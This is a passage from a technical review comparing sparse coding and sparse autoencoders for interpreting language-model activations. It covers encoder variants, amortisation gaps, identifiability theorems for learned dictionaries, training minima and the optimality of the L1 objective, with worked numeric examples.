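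For x = D₁ + D₂, the first two atoms tie. If the algorithm starts with D₁, the code goes from (0.5, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.75, 0) to (0.875, 0.75, 0), and approaches (1, 1, 0). The algorithm has to return to each atom because subtracting one changes the remainder's dot product with the other. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits the weights of all chosen atoms after every choice and reaches (1, 1, 0) in two steps.

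Versions for signed codes choose the atom with the largest absolute dot product. Here that is D₃, so they would finish in one step with the code (0, 0, −1). This code is shorter and fits x exactly, but the nonnegative model excludes it.

Choosing atoms one at a time can also lead to a wrong code. Suppose x is the sum of the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the dictionary also contains the atom (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), whose feature is absent. The dot products with x are 1, 1 and 1.2, so matching pursuit chooses the absent feature first. It then adds 0.28 of each true atom and stops, because no atom has a positive dot product with what is left. The final code is (0.28, 0.28, 1.2). Solving the L1 problem sets all the coefficients jointly, and for λ = 0.05 the solution is about (0.93, 0.93, 0.04). Refitting then gives the correct code, (1, 1, 0).

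### Learning the dictionary

For a real network, nobody knows the dictionary D in advance, so sparse coding learns it together with the weights by minimising the sum of the same objective over all training activations. Every atom is limited to length 1, because longer atoms would allow smaller weights and so a smaller penalty.

The problem is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but it isn't convex in both together. Algorithms therefore alternate between computing codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary for those codes. The result can depend on the starting dictionary.

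The simplest dictionary update is a gradient step, which moves each active atom a little towards the residual, in proportion to its weight, and then rescales it to length 1. K-SVD, the algorithm that Trifonov and colleagues applied to sentences, replaces one atom at a time. To update atom j, it collects the activations whose codes use j and subtracts the contributions of all other atoms. If the model held exactly, the remainders would all be multiples of a single direction. K-SVD uses a singular value decomposition to find the best-fitting direction and multiples, which become the new atom and its new weights. It leaves out activations that did not use atom j, so no code gains a feature in this step. The decomposition can produce negative weights, so nonnegative codes need a modified version of the algorithm.

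Each round of dictionary learning computes new codes for the training activations, and K-SVD also computes a decomposition for every atom. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) gave this amount of computation as their reason for replacing sparse coding with an autoencoder.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE has two parts:

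z = σ(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder computes the code z by subtracting a constant vector b from the activation x, multiplying by a matrix W with m rows and d columns, adding a vector c of m biases, and applying a simple nonlinear function σ. The inputs to σ are the pre-activations, one for each feature. The decoder then multiplies the code by the dictionary D and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, usually with a penalty that encourages sparsity. Some SAEs have tied weights, which means that W equals Dᵀ and each pre-activation is the dot product of x with an atom, plus a constant.

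An SAE's encoder closely resembles one step of ISTA. Starting from z = 0, the first ISTA update is max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is a ReLU encoder with weights W = ηDᵀ and every bias in c equal to −ηλ. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) used this equivalence to interpret each layer of an image network as a rough solution of a sparse-coding problem. An SAE's W and c don't have to take these values, but its encoder never computes a residual, so it can't correct its first estimate.

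The main kinds of SAE differ in σ, which determines how they make the code sparse. The table shows the code each one produces for an input whose four pre-activations are 2.0, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.5.

| Function | Which pre-activations it keeps | What controls sparsity | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive ones | L1 penalty | (2.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | the k largest for each input | k | (2.0, 0.7, 0, 0) |
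| BatchTopK, k = 2 | the nk largest in a batch of n inputs | k, as an average | (2.0, 0, 0, 0), if the batch has one other input, with 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 and −0.2 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | those above a threshold θ | L0 penalty | (2.0, 0.7, 0, 0) |

A ReLU encoder can remove the weak third feature only by lowering its pre-activation. If training lowers all the biases by 0.5, the code becomes (1.5, 0.2, 0, 0), and the remaining features are too weak. The L1 penalty shrinks them further because, as in sparse coding, it rewards small weights.

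TopK avoids the penalty. In the version that *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes, the training loss is only the squared error, and k alone sets the number of active features. The method goes back to Makhzani and Frey, who derived it from an iterative algorithm that selects the k features with the largest scores, computes their weights by least squares, updates the scores with the residual, and repeats. Their autoencoder performs only the first selection step and learns the weights by gradient descent. They found that a small k can leave some features unused, because features that the encoder doesn't select receive no training. To prevent this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

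BatchTopK uses more features for some inputs than for others. During training, an input's code depends on the other inputs in its batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) removes this dependence after training by using a fixed threshold, which is the smallest pre-activation kept in each batch, averaged over batches.

JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation v unchanged if it exceeds θ and replaces it with zero otherwise. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes this as v multiplied by a step function of v − θ, and adds to the squared error a penalty of λ for each nonzero weight. Neither the step nor the count has a useful gradient, since a small change in θ usually changes neither. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial gradient for the true one. Penalising the number of nonzero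 weights instead of their sum avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

### Three uses of the name "sparse coding"

Much of the 2023 work that applied SAEs to language models called the method "sparse coding", although it trained an encoder to compute codes instead of solving an optimisation problem for each activation. Papers also use the name for the model itself, the claim that activations are short sums of feature directions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* introduces this model separately from the optimisation problem and the fitting method. The optimisation problem defines a best dictionary and best codes for a set of activations, and an SAE is one way of looking for them.

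The input x = D₁ + D₂ gives a different code at each of these levels. The code in the model is (1, 1, 0), and the solution of the L1 problem with λ = 0.05 is (0.9, 0.9, 0). A tied ReLU encoder without biases returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the dot products of x with the atoms are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The reconstruction from this code is half of x. Doubling W corrects the code for this input, but the encoder then returns (2, 0, 0) for x = D₁, where the correct code is (1, 0, 0).

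Nonnegative least squares, which is the L1 problem with λ = 0, can return (1, 1, 0) exactly. It can also return other codes, because adding the same positive number to all three weights leaves x unchanged. A small L1 penalty favours the code with the smallest weights. Without the penalty, the ISTA update still ends at (1, 1, 0) if it starts from zero, because the third weight never becomes positive.

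Poor results from an SAE are therefore weak evidence against the sparse coding model, because the activations may be sums of a few features that the encoder fails to identify. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the model is correct either, since a code can reproduce x with the wrong features.

### What the two methods optimise, learn and cost

An SAE with an L1 penalty minimises the same kind of objective as sparse coding, but over a smaller set of codes, because one encoder must produce them all. Sparse coding can use any nonnegative vector as the code of each activation. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an SAE as sparse coding with an added constraint that depends on σ. For the same penalty, an SAE's lowest possible loss is never below that of sparse coding. In practice an SAE may still reach a lower loss, because neither method is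 guaranteed to find its best dictionary.

Sparse coding learns only the dictionary D, and anyone who has D can recompute the codes. An SAE learns D together with an encoder that has as many weights as D. During training, sparse coding updates D using codes fitted to each activation, while an SAE updates D using the codes its encoder currently returns.

Predicting codes with one learned function shared by all inputs is called amortised inference, because the computation done in training is spread over all later uses. With d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, multiplying an activation by the encoder matrix takes about 410 million multiplications, and the encoder's other operations add little computation. Each ISTA or FISTA step needs a product of the same size to compare the residual with every atom, so 100 steps take at least 100 times as much computation as the SAE's single pass. Matching pursuit needs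 one such product for each atom it chooses, unless it stores the dot products between all pairs of atoms, a table of 10 billion numbers.

Other methods lie between these two. LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network and learns their weights. It learns to predict sparse codes for a given dictionary, whereas an SAE learns the dictionary as well. One can also train an SAE, discard its encoder and solve for each code with the learned dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this inference-time optimisation in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Since the dictionary stays the same, comparing these codes with the encoder's isolates the amortisation gap, the loss in quality from using the encoder.

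### Unfamiliar combinations of features

The two methods also differ on inputs that combine familiar features in a new way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider training data in which feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. An encoder learns only from the combinations in its training data. Sparse coding solves for the code using only x and D, so it doesn't matter whether the combination is new.

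The three directions show how badly an encoder can fail. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the rows of a ReLU encoder without biases. To read feature 1 correctly on every training input, w₁ needs a dot product of 1 with D₁, 0 with D₂, and at most 0 with D₃. Because D₃ = −(D₁ + D₂), its dot product with w₁ is −1, which meets the condition. Similarly, w₃ can have dot products of −1, 0 and 1 with D₁, D₂ and D₃. Both rows then read their features correctly on every training input.

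When features 1 and 3 occur together, x = D₁ + D₃ = −D₂. The pre-activation of feature 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, and that of feature 3 is −1 + 1 = 0. To detect feature 2, w₂ must have a positive dot product with D₂, so the pre-activation of feature 2 is negative here. The encoder therefore returns (0, 0, 0), although two features are present at full strength. Solving the L1 problem with λ = 0.05 gives (0.9, 0, 0.9).

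The comparison assumes that both methods have the correct dictionary. If D is learned from the same limited training data, it may be wrong, and solving carefully for each code will not fix it.

### Why no encoder of this kind is always right

No linear map followed by a ReLU gives the right code for every input that combines two of the three directions, so the failure above does not come from a poor choice of training data. For inputs of the form aD₁ + bD₂, the result must equal a for any b, so w₁ must have a dot product of 1 with D₁ and 0 with D₂. Inputs that combine features 1 and 3 require its dot product with D₃ to be 0 as well. But D₁ = −(D₂ + D₃), so if the dot products with D₂ and D₃ are both 0, the one with D₁ must also be 0 rather than 1. A bias doesn't help, because adding a constant can't give the correct answer for all values of a.

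The encoder also gets the support wrong. Feature 1 is present at every angle from −120 to 120 degrees, but a ReLU gives a positive result only on one side of a straight line, and no half-plane matches that 240-degree region. For example, when x = 3D₁ + D₂, the tied encoder has pre-activations 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so it misses feature 2.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU must have an amortisation gap. They assume that m is larger than d and that, for some k of at least 2, every code with at most k nonzero weights can occur. They also assume that d is at least k log(m/k) and that the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry, which ensures that an ideal method could recover the codes.

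The proof uses the same kind of m-by-m table as the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, here called P, with the encoder's rows as the probes. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the pre-activation of feature i when feature j alone is present with weight 1. For the encoder to code these inputs correctly, the diagonal entries must be 1, and all other entries must be zero or negative so that the ReLU sets them to zero. If features i and j are both present with weight 1, the pre-activation of feature i is 1 + Pᵢⱼ. This must equal 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0. The same holds for every pair of features, so P is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the rank of such a table is at most d, which is smaller than m, so no such encoder exists.

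The argument depends on inputs with two features. When k = 1, negative off-diagonal entries cause no errors. For example, with the tied encoder for the three directions, every off-diagonal entry is −½, and the encoder still returns the right code for every input with a single feature.

O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for signed weights and require the code to be correct only up to sign. In that setting, a ReLU fails simply because reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of every pre-activation, so the ReLU removes a feature for either x or −x. The rank argument is more informative because it also applies to nonnegative codes. It extends to exact recovery with TopK and JumpReLU because the weight of any feature these functions keep is still a linear function of x plus a constant.

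The theorem requires exact codes for all possible inputs and sets no minimum size for the errors. The errors can be small when d is large enough, as with the linear probes of Garg and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that an encoder succeeds on most inputs from a given distribution. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders that refine their estimate over several steps, such as LISTA.

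### When one pass finds the right features

One pass can find the support even where it can't give the exact weights. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition for this when x = Dz exactly and the weights are nonnegative. Let μ be the mutual coherence of the dictionary, and let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest of the k nonzero weights. If

kμ ≤ z_min / (2z_max),

then the k atoms with the largest dot products with x are the right ones. Interference from the other active features changes each dot product by at most kμz_max. A feature that is present therefore has a dot product of at least z_min − kμz_max, and one that is absent has at most kμz_max. The condition keeps the first of these numbers at or above the second. After finding the support, a method can compute the weights by least squares, a step that Papyan and colleagues call debiasing.

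The condition requires few active features, nearly orthogonal atoms and weights of similar size. For equal weights it becomes kμ ≤ ½, which is almost the same as the coherence bound for unique codes. A million atoms in 4,096 dimensions therefore again allow at most k = 32 with the best arrangement of atoms, and k = 4 if their directions are random. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the best arrangement allows only k = 3. The corresponding condition for the L1 problem does not depend on the relative sizes of the weights when x = Dz exactly.

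Makhzani and Frey suggested that successful training shows that the learned dictionary is incoherent enough for one pass to work. A low reconstruction error doesn't establish this, because the chosen atoms can reproduce x without being the true ones.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions fail it for k = 2, since kμ = 1, but choosing the two largest dot products still finds the right pair for any input aD₁ + bD₂ with positive a and b, because the input's dot product with D₃ is always the smallest. For x = 3D₁ + D₂, the selection works even though the dot product with D₂ is negative. Least squares then gives the correct weights, 3 and 1, whereas a ReLU would have removed the second feature before this step.

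Xu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery*, extended the condition to noisy activations by subtracting μₑ/z_max from the right side, where μₑ is the largest absolute dot product between the noise and an atom. They also proved a version that uses restricted isometry instead of coherence. For equal weights, this version requires the constant δ to be below roughly 1/(8k), much stricter than the 0.41 that suffices for the L1 problem.

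Typical inputs are easier than these worst cases. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves that if the support is random and the atoms overlap little enough, a single threshold at half the smallest size a nonzero weight can have finds the support with high probability for k up to order d/log d. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) gives a similar result for a layer of ReLUs whose weights are close to the true atoms and whose biases subtract the interference expected from k active features.

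Xu and colleagues measured how often a single pass fails in a small artificial case with 128 random atoms in 64 dimensions, weights of 1 and a little noise. Selecting the k features whose true atoms had the largest dot products with the input gave an average of 0.35 wrong features at k = 4 and 2.3 at k = 12. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.5, so the worst-case condition guarantees the correct features only at k = 1, but many supports were still correct or nearly correct at k = 4.

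The same experiment shows that a dictionary suited to an iterative method may be unsuitable for a single pass. With a dictionary learned by K-SVD, choosing the k largest dot products gave 7.4 wrong features out of 12. Xu and colleagues trained another dictionary for this one-pass rule, with a penalty on overlap between atoms, and it gave 3.8. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary SAEs are similarly biased toward nearly orthogonal atoms, because a single pass can't separate features with similar directions. If a network's true feature directions overlap strongly, an SAE may therefore learn different directions that its encoder can separate more easily.

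## When the activations determine the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary can be right or wrong only if the activations determine one correct dictionary. The equation x = Dz is not enough to determine D, because for any invertible m-by-m matrix Q, the dictionary DQ⁻¹ with codes Qz gives exactly the same activations as D with codes z. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, because Qz usually has many more nonzero weights than z. The number of atoms must also be limited, since a dictionary with one atom for every activation in the dataset fits perfectly with k = 1.

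The activations can never determine the order of the atoms, because reordering the atoms and their weights together gives the same activations. The model's fixed atom length and nonnegative weights rule out changes of scale and sign, so only the order is arbitrary.

### Recovering atoms from subspaces

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparsity can be enough to determine both the dictionary and the codes. They assume that x = Dz holds exactly, that each code has at most k nonzero weights, and that the spark of D exceeds 2k, which makes the codes unique once D is known. If the data contain enough activations from every possible support, any other m-atom dictionary that fits them with k-sparse codes equals D up to the order and scale of its atoms. Unlike an earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, theirs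 does not require the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition.

The proof is geometric. With k = 1, the activations lie on m lines through the origin, and a competing dictionary of m atoms must have one atom on each line. With k = 2 and three independent atoms in three dimensions, the activations lie on three planes, and each atom points along the line where two of the planes meet. In general, the atoms in each support span a k-dimensional subspace. If the data contain enough activations from one subspace, k independent ones must share a support in the competing dictionary, and the atoms in that support therefore span the same subspace. Two subspaces whose supports differ in one atom intersect in a subspace of dimension k − 1, and repeating this step gives the lines along which the atoms point.

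This requires an enormous amount of data. If the weights are random, k + 1 activations per support are enough with probability 1, but for m = 10,000 and k = 20 that comes to about 8.5 × 10⁶² activations. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with fewer activations than their bounds require. They also describe an experiment showing that a dictionary can be correct even if its atoms look meaningless. A random matrix compressed patches of natural images to half their size before dictionary learning. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the usual oriented patterns.

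*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxed several of these conditions. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. The data also need not contain every support, as long as the supports containing a given feature have only that feature in common and every feature belongs to the same number of supports. For example, if 10,000 features are arranged in a 100-by-100 grid and each row and each column is a support, 200 supports are enough at k = 100. If the fitted dictionary has 100 atoms too many, the theorem still guarantees recovery of 9,900 of the true ones. The proof still needs more than (k − 1) × (m choose k) activations from each support, so the data can contain fewer supports, but the number of activations required is still impractical.

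Variety in the supports isn't enough without variety in the weights. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) proves that two different dictionaries can explain the same data even if every pair of atoms occurs together. A small example shows how. Take four orthogonal atoms D₁ to D₄ and define

B₁ = ½(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄), B₂ = ½(D₁ + D₂ − D₃ − D₄),
B₃ = ½(D₁ − D₂ + D₃ − D₄), B₄ = ½(D₁ − D₂ − D₃ + D₄).

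If every activation combines two atoms with weights of 1 or −1, both dictionaries fit all the activations with k = 2. For instance, D₁ + D₂ = B₁ + B₂ and D₁ − D₂ = B₃ + B₄. A single activation 2D₁ + D₂ rules out the B dictionary at k = 2, because it needs all four B atoms. The weights in this example can be positive or negative. For dictionaries with m no larger than d, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) suggests that nonnegative weights would reduce the number of activations needed to determine the dictionary.

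### A theory of atomic features

These theorems compare dictionaries of known size and sparsity. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues compared the true dictionary with alternatives that have fewer atoms or that use a different number of atoms per input. Here M and K refer to the true dictionary, and m and k to any competing or fitted one. Peng and colleagues call K the description length.

Their theory starts from one postulate. Every activation equals Dz exactly, where z is nonnegative and has at most K nonzero weights, and D satisfies a lower restricted isometry: for a fixed γ above zero,

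‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries of either sign. Two atoms with a dot product of 0.5 are no obstacle if γ is at most 0.71. Two opposite atoms violate the condition for every γ, because giving both a weight of 1 produces the zero vector. The theory therefore excludes the opposed pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, although the general sparse-coding model allows them.

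The uniqueness theorem also requires the codes to be K-rich, meaning that for every set of K features, the codes that use only those features must not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, for example, the pairs of weights must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length produces only finitely many codes, which always lie on finitely many such lines. It therefore can't strictly satisfy the condition when K is at least 2, and richness is an idealisation of very large and varied data.

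By Theorem 1, under these assumptions, no exact dictionary has k smaller than K, and one with M atoms and k = K must be the true dictionary up to the order of its atoms. An exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs k of at least 2K. The theorem covers only competing dictionaries that satisfy the lower restricted isometry at their own sparsity level. The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. For example, if the true atoms point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane and K = 1, the two atoms at 0 and 90 degrees form an exact dictionary with k = 2.

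The proof for smaller dictionaries matches each true atom with a competing atom of its own:

1. Activations from one true support may use several competing supports. Since there are finitely many of those, richness implies that at least one of them spans the whole subspace of the true support.
2. Each true atom is therefore a combination of at most k competing atoms. Draw a link from the true atom to each of them.
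3. Any s true atoms, with s at most 2K, are linearly independent, so together they link to at least s competing atoms.
4. Any K true atoms lie in the span of a single competing support, so together they link to at most k competing atoms. If k is below 2K, that is at most 2K − 1.

By Hall's theorem on matchings, every true atom can have a different partner if every set of true atoms links to at least as many competing atoms. Step 3 establishes this condition only for sets of up to 2K true atoms. Peng and colleagues use step 4 to extend it to all sets. If some set violated the condition, then 2K + 1 true atoms in a smallest such set could be connected in a tree whose 2K edges each stand for a different competing atom linked to both ends. Colouring these true atoms black and white so that neighbours differ puts at most K of them in one colour. Every edge has an end in that colour, so those K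 or fewer true atoms link to at least 2K competing atoms, which contradicts step 4. The matching therefore exists, and the competitor has at least M atoms.

For almost every choice of true atoms, a bound that Peng and colleagues credit to Sitharam and colleagues is much stronger. An exact dictionary with m atoms, where m exceeds d, needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M.

With d = 4,096, removing 10 percent of the atoms raises k to at least 411, whatever K was.

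None of this shows that real activations have such a dictionary. Peng and colleagues point out that the conclusion is so strong that it could count as evidence against the postulate, because SAEs of different sizes, or trained from different random seeds, learn different features.

### Dictionaries that are too small

They answer that an SAE usually has far fewer atoms than the network has features, so it can recover only some of the features. By Theorem 2, the recovery principle, these include the most frequent features.

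Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most frequent. T(m) is also the average number of active features from outside the top m. The theorem considers dictionaries with m atoms, k = K and the lower restricted isometry, whose mean squared error is within a constant factor C₀ of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary recovers every feature with

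pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some learned atom has a cosine close to 1 with the true one, and that its weight, after thresholding, is active on nearly the same inputs.

T(m) appears because one possible dictionary consists of the m most frequent true atoms with their true weights. Its average squared error is at most K·T(m), so a near-optimal dictionary has error at most C₀K·T(m). If feature i is frequent enough relative to this error, the fitted dictionary must accurately reconstruct many of the supports that contain it. The proof shows that each of these supports spans nearly the same subspace as some set of K learned atoms. Intersecting the subspaces isolates one learned atom close to Dᵢ, as in the proof of Hillar and Sommer.

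Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. The tail T(m) is then roughly proportional to m^(1−α)/(α − 1), and solving the condition for i gives

i ≤ ((α − 1)/C)^(1/α) · m^(1−1/α).

The table shows how many features this guarantees if C is 1 and the supply of rare features is unlimited.

| α | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 | 63 |
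| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 585 | 12,600 |

Larger dictionaries recover more features, but a smaller share of their atoms is guaranteed to match true features. When the frequency exponent α is 1, the guarantee disappears unless the number of atoms m is close to the number of features M. With 100,000 atoms for a million features, even the most frequent feature fails the condition. In measurements reviewed by Shi and colleagues, token frequencies have an exponent near 1, though feature frequencies could fall off differently.

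The actual constant makes the guarantee far weaker. The formulas in the proof give a C of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for K = 20, and more than 10¹⁹ even for K = 2. With constants this large, the theorem guarantees nothing for an undersized dictionary unless the omitted features almost never occur. Peng and colleagues describe the bound as weak, and their simulations with different k recover a much larger share of features than the bound guarantees. The theorem is useful in practice for its predictions, mainly that dictionaries of different sizes, or fitted to different data, should share their most frequent features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models.

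### Parents and children

Theorem 2 requires that for every pair of features, each is sometimes active without the other. Hierarchies violate this, because any input with the feature "labrador" also has the feature "dog". Theorem 3 covers a simple case where features come in families of one parent and two children. Whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is active too. Each child must have at least a fixed minimum probability of being the active one, whichever other families are present, and the weights of parent and child must vary enough to be told apart. All three features are recoverable if the parent's frequency is at least C·T(m/3), where m/3 is rounded down and T is now summed over families. We divide m by three because each family needs three atoms.

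In this case the theorem guarantees only that the learned features are active on the right inputs. It can't guarantee the directions because of an identity. If the child is active only when the parent is, then for any λ

z_parent D_parent + z_child D_child = (z_parent + λz_child) D_parent + z_child (D_child − λD_parent).

The right side is a code for the same activation with a different direction for the child, which can be rescaled to length 1. If λ is positive, both features are active on the same inputs as before, so we can't distinguish the two versions by their reconstruction or by the number of active features.

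If λ is negative, the child's direction absorbs part of the parent's, and the parent's weight shrinks on inputs with the child. Both features still fire on the same inputs as long as that weight stays positive. With λ = −1 and a child weight of 1, a parent weight of 2 falls to 1, but a parent weight of 1 falls to 0. In the second case, the learned parent doesn't fire even though the true parent is present, a problem known as feature absorption. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a child's weight can be arbitrarily large relative to its parent's, which would make the new parent weight negative for any negative λ.

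They also give an informal account of why a parent might disappear and return as dictionaries grow. Suppose the parent is "pet" and the children are "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one atom for the family learns a mixture that fires for every pet. With two atoms, the best it can learn is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn the parent and both children separately. This fits the theorem's requirement of three atoms per family.

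### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 2 allows the fitted dictionary to be inexact, but the true dictionary must reproduce every activation exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar's result suggests that small errors need not rule out uniqueness, although it doesn't cover undersized dictionaries.

The recovery principle assumes that every input has exactly K active features. It also assumes that, for each set of active features that occurs, the weights take all combinations of values between 0 and 1, with a probability density bounded above and below. Not every combination of features has to occur. Real features whose strengths rise and fall together would violate the assumption about weights, even if the sets of active features varied freely.

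Two features that always occur together are a more basic obstacle. Their joint contribution lies in a plane, and the data may not determine which two directions in that plane are the atoms. If the features occasionally occur apart, they can be separated in principle, but the constant C grows as this becomes rarer.

Near-optimality requires an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. When m is at least M, the lowest possible error is zero, so the theorem applies only to a perfect fit. If m = M and the codes are rich, Theorem 1 implies that a perfect fit uses the true codes. An ordinary SAE can't compute these codes when M exceeds d and K is at least 2, by the rank argument in the previous section. When m is less than M, the lowest error is positive, so an SAE could come within a constant factor of it.

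The fitted dictionary must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition, which ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms, so the theorem doesn't cover those SAEs. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same error tolerance choose different features on some inputs. The codes could therefore differ even if every training run found the same dictionary. They propose requiring restricted isometry only for pairs of supports that occur in the data. Researchers can estimate this condition, but not the full one, from a trained SAE. Together with a good fit and sufficiently varied supports, it makes the codes nearly unique.

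Finally, the theorem assumes that whoever fits the dictionary knows K. If k is set to another value, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Where training can get stuck

Training may not find the true dictionary even when it is the best one. Hillar and Sommer left open the question of when learning algorithms converge. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this problem for SAEs and related methods. They approximated the training loss by the errors on inputs with a single active feature. As long as the set of true features that each learned feature responds to stays fixed, this approximate loss is convex in the encoder alone and in the decoder alone but, as in sparse coding, not in both together.

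They illustrate a bad solution with two orthogonal features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two atoms. The first atom activates with a weight of 1 on either input and reconstructs both as (½, ½). The second never activates. The squared error is ½ for each input, or 1 in total, and every gradient is zero. Adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the error, so this is a partial minimum. A solution with zero error exists, but the unused atom receives no gradient toward it.

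The unused feature matters more than the mixing in this example, because any SAE with only one working feature has an error of at least 1, even if it represents one input perfectly and ignores the other. Reinitialising unused features, a common remedy, therefore addresses the cause directly. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model, the SAE reached a lower final loss.

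They prove that such partial minima are common. Every grouping of the true features has a corresponding partial minimum with positive loss, provided that at least one group has several members and an encoder can assign each group to one learned feature. They also show that if an encoder can represent a group of related concepts with one feature, it can split off one member and leave the rest together, which resembles feature absorption. Neither theorem shows how often training ends in such a state.

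They also show that zero loss doesn't guarantee recovery when the dictionary has more atoms than there are features. For example, the sum of two learned atoms at 30 degrees on either side of a true atom can reproduce it exactly. This uses two active features instead of one, so a tight limit on k would exclude this solution.

The analysis covers only extremely sparse codes. If each of m features is active with probability p, the approximation error can be as large as m²p² times the largest squared error on any input. The bound is informative only when mp, the average number of active features, is well below 1. Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark had about 10 active features on average, but a TopK SAE still recovered 84.9 percent of 1,000 features, so bad minima did not prevent it from learning most of them. Adding a penalty that tied some learned features to known directions raised recovery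 among the remaining features to 87.6 percent.

Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a modified SAE recovers the true features under a particular model of the data, but also an analysis in which the optimal SAE recovers them only under stringent sparsity conditions.

### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Better optimisation would not help if the objective favours the wrong features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studied the best solutions to the L1 problem with a learned dictionary and a constant vector b. The code for each activation is chosen freely, so the results do not depend on the limits of an encoder. Independent sparse features can be stable under this objective, but an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another feature, with a different direction, is active.

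The identity for parents and children explains why. If the parent and child each have weight 1 and their atoms are orthogonal, the L1 penalty is 2. A single atom halfway between them gives the same activation with a weight of √2, about 1.41. Moving even a little of the parent's direction into the child's lowers the penalty, which keeps falling until the parent no longer fires on some inputs with the child. The L1 objective therefore favours absorption, or splitting the parent into separate features for its children.

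This is consistent with Theorem 3, in which large dictionaries recover parents and children together, because the two results concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues minimise squared error with at most K active features, so activating both a parent and its child adds no penalty within that limit. Dorrell's objective penalises every unit of weight. Nested features can therefore be optimal with a fixed K but not with an L1 penalty.

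The L1 objective can also produce atoms that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows this for activations that vary along a single line, when the penalty is small. If more than half of the activations sit at one extreme value, one atom is enough. Otherwise the optimal dictionary has two opposite atoms, which the theory of Peng and colleagues excludes.

The L1 objective also doesn't reveal the true number of features. If two atoms are active on the same input, a single atom in the direction of their weighted sum can replace them without increasing the total weight. So with unlimited atoms, an optimal dictionary can give every activation its own atom and use k = 1. Activations in the same direction from b can share an atom, and those within a distance λ of b need none. The lower restricted isometry in Theorem 2 rules out such a dictionary by forbidding atoms that are too close together.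 Dorrell also shows that one can rewrite the problem as a convex one given at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N activations, or about 500 billion atoms for a million activations.

Dorrell checked the condition on pairs of features in an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 sufficiently active features violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French and German Wikipedia, code or activations from other layers. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so passing it is consistent with successful training but does not show that the learned features are the network's own.

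## Tests on synthetic data: sparse coding against sparse autoencoders

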